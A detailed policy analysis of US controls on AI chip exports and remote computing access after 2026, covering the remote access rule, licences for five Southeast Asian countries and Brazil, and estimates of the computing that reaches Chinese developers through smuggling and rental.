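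IAPS would extend the Senate text to managed platforms, because companies can train models on them as well as on bare machines. It is more cautious about including finished software, because a loose definition could give the executive branch power over ordinary online services. But it also notes that including finished software would let Congress state what BIS may and may not do about models, and BIS would then have less need to stretch rules on military intelligence.

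Adding "software as a service" to the Senate bill would not by itself produce a clear rule. The bill applies to remote access to items on the Commerce Control List, which has had no entry for model weights since November. The list does include the chips, so BIS could argue that anyone using a chatbot is remotely using the H100s behind it. But that control would apply equally to Mythos and to a program that writes birthday cards, as long as both ran on advanced chips. To single out the most capable models, BIS would need to add an entry describing them.

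Which customers are covered matters just as much. The Senate text covers only the governments of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, organisations located or headquartered there, and people under their jurisdiction. Even if it also covered finished software, it would not have supported an order against Legion's staff in Canada.

### Access tiers that laboratories run

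Developers already restrict their strongest models without waiting for Congress. When Anthropic updated its model in November, it kept the two existing versions, Fable and Mythos. Fable is generally available with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

| | What it covered | How it sorted | Who decided |
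|---|---|---|---|
| 4E091 | Closed weights trained with 10^26 or more operations | By destination, exporter and security | BIS |
| Order of 12 June | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | By nationality | Commerce |
| Permission of 26 June | Use of Mythos 5 | By employer | Commerce |
| Mythos 5.2 | Use of the model with fewer safeguards | By the organisation's field of work | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.2 | Dangerous requests | By the content of the request | Anthropic |

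Fable's filters sort requests, so Anthropic does not have to know who is asking. When it launched Fable 5, the company set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anything let through by a small mistake would still be harmless. But a defender checking their own company's code may look exactly like an attacker to the filters. The Mythos tier is useful because it lets known defenders bypass them.

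Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging bypasses. The scale would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, Commerce and Anthropic could at least have debated the technique's score before anyone shut down the model.

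Governments have begun to influence these tiers. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. On 26 June another developer gave its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government, according to Mayer Brown. OpenAI had already complained that government reviews of its model were not sustainable, Axios reported. The system may not be fully voluntary in practice, because BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer stayed outside it, as Kessler pointed out in his July testimony, according to S&P Global.

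The tiers solve much of the practical problem that defeated the June order, because a developer can vet a few hundred organisations but cannot check the passports of hundreds of millions of users. However, a private company still decides which hospital or security firm deserves the stronger model, and Reddie points out that its commercial interests may differ from the public's. A rejected applicant has no licensing law to rely on. The government also still lacked remedies in proportion to the problem and a standard way to evaluate models, both of which Rasser (2026) considers essential in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

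### Models that anyone can download

Access controls work only if somebody can refuse a request. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run it on their own machines, and neither the developer nor a government can cut them off by closing an account. The commentator adakonig makes this point in the newsletter *The Wrong Lever*.

This was a practical problem in June. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable on the disputed task, is open-weight. For 18 days, an attacker could have downloaded it and done what Commerce feared, while security teams that had relied on Fable had to work without it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, concluded that the shutdown had hurt defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

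Commerce also gave foreign customers a reason to avoid American models. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch and other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

Anthropic says its closed model Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If that is true, attackers cannot get the same help from an open model such as Kimi K2.7, and restricting Mythos 5 gives defenders time to find and repair flaws first. The benefit lasts only until open models catch up. If that took nine months, a control imposed at release would help for nine months, and one imposed after a six-month dispute would help for three.

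BIS had already built this limit into 4E091 by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. The same exemption would suit a control on access. Before acting, Commerce would have had to compare Fable with Kimi on the ability that worried it, and it would have had to end the control once an open model caught up. The exemption would also adjust to progress better than a fixed FLOP threshold, since the standard would rise whenever someone published a stronger open model.

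A government that wants to prevent a dangerous open model has to control the computing used to train it, before the developer publishes it. After publication, the government can control only the computing used to run the model, and a small user needs very little. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold a model with one trillion 8-bit weights. Sixteen chips are about 2% of the threshold in the remote access rule, so even a company based in Beijing could rent them in Osaka without the data centre needing a licence.

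## The case for keeping the border as the main control

Some people would keep the main control on chip shipments, where it has been since 2022, because officials can count them. They think BIS should use export licences to set terms for the shipments that worry it most and keep wider limits on renting computing power in reserve.

Tan (2026) sets out the arguments for waiting in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Tan thinks the United States will eventually need some access controls if it keeps trying to hold frontier AI back from China. Most of the arguments are about timing, so someone could accept them all and still favour access controls in a few years.

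### Saving the cut-off for later

Tan sees a logic in the restraint that BIS showed under both Biden and Trump. The United States could cut Chinese developers off from rented chips very quickly, but only once, because companies that lost their leases would find other computing and a second ban would have little effect. If BIS acts while Chinese AI is a modest threat, it gives up a sanction it might badly need in a crisis.

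This applies more to a total ban than to a licensing system. Under § 744.24, BIS could approve a lease for a year, then either refuse to renew it or renew it for fewer chips. But a Chinese company that plans several years ahead may treat any licence requirement as a warning and start moving to domestic chips at once. Even a mild control therefore makes a later ban less effective.

Waiting to end Chinese developers' leases of computing abroad strengthens the sanction only if their renting grows faster than their domestic supply. Suppose a developer gets 60 units of computing from Chinese chips and rents another 40 abroad. Ending the leases now would take away 40% of its computing. If its domestic supply triples to 180 units and its leases stay the same, ending them would take away only 18%. Tan reports signs that American leverage is already waning, since Beijing has been making technology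 companies use more Chinese chips and has responded coolly to the offer of Nvidia's H200.

The case for waiting also depends on the claim that acting now would gain little. Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. Tan considers that enough to adapt a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. This seems to underestimate the chips. A Blackwell chip has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so INF Tech had the equivalent of some 5,200 H100s. In 90 days they could complete a training run of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a sixth of 10^26. Tan also mentions that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to lease 15,000 Blackwell chips from a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. Those chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

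A government that plans to end leases later also needs the power to do so. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. Ending them in the third year would leave operators with buildings and power contracts they could not easily pay for. People who want to wait therefore have a reason to support RASA, since Congress could give BIS the power and BIS could decline to use it. Tan suggests that having the power, even unused, might win concessions from China.

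### Dependence and intelligence

Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing ties foreign developers to American technology. A company that has written its software for Nvidia's chips must rework much of it to switch to Huawei's, and it has little reason to do so while it can rent Nvidia's. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that cutting off all of China would encourage it to build its own industry.

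Supporters of access controls reply that renting gives Chinese developers time to catch up with American ones and then compete for their customers. Both claims can be true, because a company can depend on Nvidia's chips and still sell a model that competes with OpenAI's. Nvidia earns money whether or not the model competes with OpenAI's, but OpenAI loses some if it does. Tan adds that easy renting makes Beijing feel less dependent on buying American chips, which weakens the leverage Washington gets from licensing sales.

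The intelligence argument comes from Tan, who suggests that leaving Chinese developers on American clouds might show US agencies how good their models are becoming. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government obtain information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, but they have the technical means to do so. Tan leaves open whether the intelligence gained outweighs the harm to security, and wants Congress to find out before it bars these developers from American clouds.

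Chinese companies probably know about this risk. Tan thinks they most likely prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. If so, the customers of most interest to American agencies have already moved to places where they are harder to watch. That would be a reason to keep American clouds open to Chinese customers and restrict foreign clouds. Section 744.24 comes close to doing this, since it probably does not restrict data centres in the United States.

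### Retaliation and the pull of Chinese chips

China has retaliated against wider export controls before. In 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to the majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Partly in response, and partly because of American tariffs, China's commerce ministry imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. Tan regards the truce as a tactical pause and notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American arms makers need.

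The same episode supports the opposite view, because Washington obtained continued access to rare earths partly by suspending its expanded controls. A government with more restrictions has more to offer in negotiations. China's commerce ministry seems open to such a bargain over the remote access rule, since it threatened countermeasures but also called for settling differences through consultation, according to Global Times. However, access controls used for bargaining may be removed in the next deal, and they cannot protect national security for long if negotiators trade them away.

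Tan also reports that some analysts worry access rules will push other countries towards Chinese chips. BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware, so data centres would have to do most of the checking of tenants. An operator in Thailand that had to investigate the owners of every large customer might decide that Huawei's chips were less trouble, even if slower. The Thai government might later adopt Chinese technical standards as well. *Beyond Chips*, from the US policy institute American Action Forum, similarly argues that when allies do not share controls, foreign suppliers can take the business that American companies give up.

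For now, that operator would have trouble finding enough Chinese chips. Tan writes that Chinese providers have a severe shortage of chips for export, and American Action Forum reports that US companies accounted for 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The risk is greater later on, because much of Southeast Asia's equipment is still to be bought. Tan expects the market for shared data-centre space to grow 42% faster there than elsewhere over the next five to seven years. If Chinese factories catch up by then, burdensome American rules could influence which chips the region's operators choose.

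### Conditions on a border licence

A border control can govern access if the licence for a shipment sets conditions on who may use the chips. Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had this power over foreign data centres but had not historically used it. BIS had already included such conditions in its January rule on chip sales to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026).

The rule gives case-by-case review to Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial.

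If Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen, it must certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that making the chips will not take up factory capacity needed for American customers. A US laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must also confirm the chips' performance before they are exported, though it may test a sample rather than every chip.

Shipments to China and Macau are capped at 50% of what Nvidia ships for use in the United States. This cap does more to protect American customers' supply than to limit China's computing. If Nvidia shipped one million H200s for American use, it could ship 500,000 to China and Macau, subject to licences. Those 500,000 chips would have a combined TPP about 660 times the threshold in the remote access rule. The cap would also rise with shipments for American use, and it sets no limit for any single buyer.

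Other conditions require the Shenzhen company to screen out unauthorised remote users and to control how its customers use the rented machines to train and run models. The application must also list remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS can therefore block the export if it objects to a proposed remote user.

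BIS expected the change to bring in only 100 more applications a year. Officials can read that many closely, and the seller has a strong reason to answer their questions because it cannot ship until they are satisfied. This is an advantage over trying to track thousands of changing leases.

The advantage shrinks after delivery. The list of remote users describes the Chinese company's plans when the seller applied, and that same company has to keep unauthorised users out. American officials can't easily inspect its data centre. If the company breaks the conditions, BIS can refuse the next shipment but cannot switch off the hardware already delivered. With a lease in Osaka, by contrast, the Japanese operator could end the tenant's access.

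### Licences for five more countries

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined access controls with a new, ordinary border control in a single rule. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold to buyers there might end up in China.

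The control on large leases could not stop smuggling by itself. It applies only when the seller knows that a data centre will serve Chinese companies, and a buyer that plans to smuggle the chips onward is unlikely to tell the seller. A licence for a lease also does not help if the chips never reach the data centre. A destination licence lets BIS question the buyer before shipment, whatever the seller knows.

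*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who raided its local subsidiary found unused server racks with the processors missing, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips. On 24 November, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026).

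Exporters don't need the new destination licence to supply companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided they meet certain reporting requirements. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American company's local subsidiary each order 2,000 H100s for data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Malaysian company's supplier must apply for a licence and wait, while the subsidiary's supplier can ship and file a report. If either buyer then wants to lease 800 of the chips to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence under § 744.24, because the exemption doesn't cover large leases.

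The exemption makes some sense for enforcement, since US authorities can demand records from a US parent company and penalise it if chips disappear. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The American companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, by Tan's figures. They can now get chips there with less delay than a Malaysian competitor with a clean record.

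The five-country list is much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule or a later global licensing draft that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. The Secretary of Commerce can still add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

### What the five governments said

None of the governments defended the diversion of chips to China. Singapore called itself a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their Singapore links to get round other countries' laws. It soon agreed with Washington to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country had prepared for the rule, did not want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely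 at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the effect on investment and consulting companies, as Ang reports.

Brazil's government began to assess the impact of the US restriction on chip sales, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stresses that the measure is not a general embargo, but warns that it could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centres that Brazil encourages through its Redata scheme. A publicly owned supercomputer seems an unlikely route for smuggling chips to China, but it still needs a licence because the requirement is based on the country and exempts only American companies.

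Malaysia has more at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. One former manager of a data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rules. The rule may not have caused all of the damage, since bankers were already saying on 13 November, three days before BIS filed the rule, that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

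Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with US AI chip rules and said the rules would give investors clear direction. He also planned to ask Washington how the rules would affect licensing and services to third parties. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he had not yet received evidence that tenants in Malaysia had traded or reexported chips illegally, and that he said, "We cannot simply accuse."

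By 1 December, Johari had told parliament that Malaysian officials lacked complete records of who was importing Nvidia's chips and had asked the United States for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Such gaps, in a country with 117 approved data-centre projects, weaken the argument that border controls are preferable because chips are easy to count. American Action Forum likewise blames smuggling mainly on the lack of any effective way to track chips at scale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require stronger tracking and make chip companies report suspected misuse.

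The new licences should help with this, because suppliers will have to name each buyer in an application, or in a report if the buyer is American. If BIS shared those names, Malaysia could compare them with its own customs records and inspect the data centres. It would still know little about chips that arrived before November.

Tan warned in May that access controls would make host countries lose revenue and relationships, and would extend American authority over infrastructure in their territory. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, promised to enforce export laws but said Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips there.

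Keeping the control at the border would also cause this friction. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers is outside § 744.24, but it now needs American permission to buy chips. The destination licence therefore affects more honest companies than the access control does. A control on leases is more intrusive for the operators it covers, because it continues for as long as they serve the customer, but governments in the region might reasonably prefer it to a licence for every purchase.

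### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 technologies, including some that involve AI models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, published that month, reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which let one company's software send requests to another's.

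Suppose a company in Hangzhou has a restricted model and a customer in Jakarta. The draft controls would apply if the company installed the model on servers in Indonesia, but not if it kept the model in Hangzhou and answered the customer's requests over the internet. BIS drew a similar distinction in its 2014 opinion on online software.

The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The line it chose also suits a country that wants foreign customers for its AI, because the company in Hangzhou keeps its visibility and its power to cut off access. Tan says the United States has the same advantages when Chinese developers rent American computing.

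The draft exempts technology already published as open source or in research papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Foreign companies could therefore keep installing published Chinese models on their own servers. Until the final version takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, an October article in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

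## How much computing reaches restricted users by sale, smuggling and rental

Smuggled and rented chips together probably supply about half of the computing available to Chinese companies. Researchers estimated both routes in 2026, but the figures are too close and too uncertain to show which is larger. Controls on access should come early if Chinese developers rent most of their advanced computing, but the border needs attention first if they rely mostly on smuggled chips.

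The fullest count is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk in spring 2026. Two other reports cover one route each. *Diversion and resale*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, estimates smuggling through the end of 2025. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published a month later in the newsletter The Substrate, estimates rental. All figures below are in H100-equivalents.

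| Route | Central estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
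| Rented chips | 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million | King |

By Zakaria's figures, rental provides 36% of the 2.8 million total and smuggling provides 16%. Replacing his figures for those two routes with Epoch AI's and King's gives each route about 25%. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, likewise says the two together provide "almost half" of China's AI computing.

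The legal purchases were mostly chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet the American rules at the time. About 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold until April 2025, make up nearly half of the total. Sales of the stronger H200 now need licences, reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, according to King. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so one customer's full allowance would be about 100 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

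Huawei made more than three quarters of the domestic total. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. But Chinese companies can already build large sites without American chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equal to about 123,000 H100s. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, may own and use the site.

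### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling from both ends of the supply chain. At the supply end, it listed allegations in indictments and news reports that chips had gone missing or left legitimate channels. The allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling.

The last adjustment, for undetected smuggling, matters most. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have probably found about 25% of the smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If all the allegations were true, 300,000 detected chips would mean a total of 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and three million at 10%. After all the adjustments, Epoch AI's median estimate is 530,000 chips.

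For the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then combined this estimate with the supply-end estimate, which it gave more weight, by repeatedly drawing a random value from each and averaging the two.

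The published estimates share evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Epoch AI took its method for counting sellers from a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Zakaria took his 2024 figure from it. Zakaria also treated the study's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, although some were older, weaker A100s. Epoch AI converts that year's chips to about 103,000 H100-equivalents.

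A single case can also change the result substantially. Prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, and when this was reported, Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of chips to dollars that Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is below Epoch AI's range, but it covers only one country.

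The newsletter SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. Its report *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which is probably too high. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million chips. SemiAnalysis published its figure in late 2026, so the figure may include months of smuggling that Epoch AI's does not.

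### Counting rented chips

King's lower figure of 670,000 comes from press reports of Chinese companies renting American chips. For an upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing, which left about 16 million. King next subtracted the chips that American AI laboratories use, which left 11 million, and sorted through the smaller buyers, which left nine million that anyone might rent.

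Nobody thinks Chinese companies rent all nine million. King considers 670,000 the likely figure if the reports are accurate. That figure counts only reported deals, and some deals never reach the press, so the true total should be higher.

Zakaria tried to account for unreported deals. He assigned a range of sizes to each cluster that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and multiplied the total to cover undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is a guess that Zakaria calls "the mother of all uncertainties". The biggest unknown is a ByteDance cluster run with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

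Chinese companies seem able to use these chips for large-scale training, though Zakaria doubts it because of the delay in sending data between countries. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, and engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and collect results. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

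### Why the figures do not simply add up

A smuggled chip usually stays in China for years, but a Chinese company may rent a chip one month and an American company may rent it the next. Epoch AI's 660,000 is the number of chips that arrived over two years, while King's 670,000 is closer to a measure of what Chinese companies can use at once.

The same chips can also appear in both counts. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, rented chips to Chinese customers and is suspected of smuggling others into China. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* reported that a network linked to the company helped move 240,000 banned chips into China. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) noted that the $7.5 billion covered both chips and access to computing, and that the account did not establish how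 much physically reached China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, so Epoch AI counts only about 50,000 as missing.

The percentage that rental would add to China's computing depends on whether smuggled chips are counted in the existing total. King says rental could add over 60%, a figure that IAPS repeats. If 670,000 rented chips are 60% of the total, the total is about 1.1 million, close to what Chinese companies own without smuggled chips. If the total also includes Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips, rental would add only about 38%.

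The total also depends on which version of Epoch AI's data is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported on 6 April that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that smuggled chips were included from 30 April, so adding them to later versions would count them twice. Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had removed an error of about one million H100-equivalents from its world total. That error was as large as Zakaria's estimate of all Chinese rental.

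Chips that count as the same number of H100-equivalents can also differ in usefulness. The unit measures how fast a chip calculates, but running a finished model also depends heavily on memory. Zakaria points out that an H20 may run models better than an H100, even though it counts as only 15% of one. Huawei's chips may be slower than advertised, and Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of smuggled chips.

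### Working backwards from demand

Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk the day after Zakaria, estimated that China's chatbots, business software, video tools and other AI services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. He assumed that 55% of installed chips are busy at any moment, which raised the number needed to 431,000, and he added 128,000 for training. He also assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at a given time, because the rest are in transit, in reserve or waiting to be installed. Dividing the combined 559,000 by 20% gave 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total.

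The match between Corvino's total and Zakaria's is weaker support for either than it looks. Corvino's depends on his assumption that 20% of the chips are working at any time. It falls to 1.9 million if 30% are working and rises to 5.6 million if 10% are. He also seems to count idle chips twice, since he had already added them to the services' total before dividing by 20%. Without that addition, and with training averaging about 34,000 H100-equivalents over a year, about 271,000 are working at any time, and dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million. The two totals also cover different things. Corvino's is for chips that China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's is for chips it rents.

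### The known leases

Three leases are well enough documented to compare with the remote access rule's threshold of about 760 H100s.

| Customer | Chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia | 5,200 | 7 |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider | 34,000 | 45 |
| ByteDance | 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | 82,000 | 108 |

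Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that ByteDance planned to use the cluster for research and development through the operator Aolani Cloud, and that Nvidia considered the arrangement legal. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries' AI chip imports at 790 million TPP each over three years. The ByteDance cluster has about 1.6 times that much.

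All three leases are far above the threshold, so BIS could raise it fivefold and still cover them. Together they provide about 121,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of King's figure, and the two largest account for about 96% of that total. The rest of King's estimate depends on clusters such as the one in Johor, whose size is less certain.

The accounts of DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company, also suggest that a few customers dominate. Its largest customer provided 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and its top two together provided 84.3%, according to Reuters figures cited by 황 (2026) in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. Reuters presumed the largest was ByteDance. If the wider market is as concentrated, BIS could reach most of the computing Chinese companies rent by ruling on a few dozen large applications.

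### What each route takes to police

Tan cites findings by Congress's audit agency that enforcing hardware rules already leaves BIS with little spare capacity, and the November rule has added to the bureau's work on both routes.

To stop smuggling, officials have to find chips that several people are trying to hide. Reporters have found 70 to 100 sellers in China, many of them handling a few dozen chips at a time. Inspections can also fail. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, yet Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

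Smuggling looks easier to control at the supply end. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the computing in Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations. If undetected smuggling is similarly concentrated, supervising a few server makers and large buyers more closely would achieve more than pursuing small sellers. But large schemes are easier to notice, so the list probably overstates their share.

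Large leases are harder to hide because the chips stay in a building with a power supply and the operator has to bill someone. At about $7 per chip-hour, a lease of B200s at the threshold would cost roughly $20 million a year. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company and disguise its location, as Tan warns, but the operator would have good reason to ask where the money came from. Many customers have also signed leases of five to seven years, so one investigation can cover a long period of use.

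The number of providers is manageable. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's ownership data, and all but Meta are major cloud providers. Smaller providers are harder to supervise. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for AI computing, tracks more than 200 data-centre companies.

Large leases are therefore a sensible early target, even if smuggling supplies just as much computing. An official can decide whether to allow a lease of 36,000 chips by examining one contract, while finding as many smuggled chips might take dozens of investigations. The argument is weaker for small leases, because there are more customers to check and each accounts for less computing.

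### The market since the rule

Chinese companies expected restrictions before BIS announced them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that the companies were trying to reserve chips abroad because they feared a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would lead Washington to restrict remote access.

Two weeks later, providers in Asia that had sold to Tencent and other Chinese customers had spare capacity and were offering it to American buyers, according to Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's index for Nvidia's B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, when it was still 58% higher than a year earlier. The rule had been in force for only five days by then, so the index is weak evidence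 of its lasting effect.

Suppliers and lenders have also become cautious. *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) cites an industry insider who said Nvidia would temporarily stop server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It also reports that lenders had delayed loans to a company with many Chinese clients and a data centre in Malaysia. Some of the slowdown therefore comes from businesses avoiding risk before BIS has decided many applications, and it could ease once they know what BIS will allow.

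Stan reports that a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. If it has the usual eight chips, a buyer could rent eight chips abroad for almost seven years for the same money, at November's price. Few companies had reason to pay that much while renting was legal. Companies that lose their leases may now consider it, so the rule could increase smuggling. The same insider expects Chinese companies to build more data centres with domestic chips, even if they earn less from them.

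### Data that would settle the question

BIS did not say how much computing the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The agency should soon be able to estimate this much better, because existing data centres above the threshold must obtain licences by 17 February 2027. BIS could publish the total computing covered by the licence applications, broken down by host country, without naming anyone. It could also publish the share going to the five largest customers, which would show whether DayOne is typical.

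The applications will not cover leases below the threshold or, probably, any data centres in the United States. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would tell him. A reporting requirement like the one the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would provide that figure without banning any customer.

Regular counts of chips by serial number at the data centres that bought them would be the most useful evidence on smuggling, as Nvidia's count at Megaspeed suggests. Researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces can show which chips a developer used, but not whether it rented them in Johor or bought them in Shenzhen.

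If the February applications add up to several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, King's estimate will look sound and BIS will know who most of the large customers are. A much smaller total could mean that Chinese companies never rented that much, had ended their leases, or were renting covertly through other companies. A rise in grey-market prices over the same months would suggest that some Chinese companies had turned to smuggled chips and that BIS needed to move staff back to the border.

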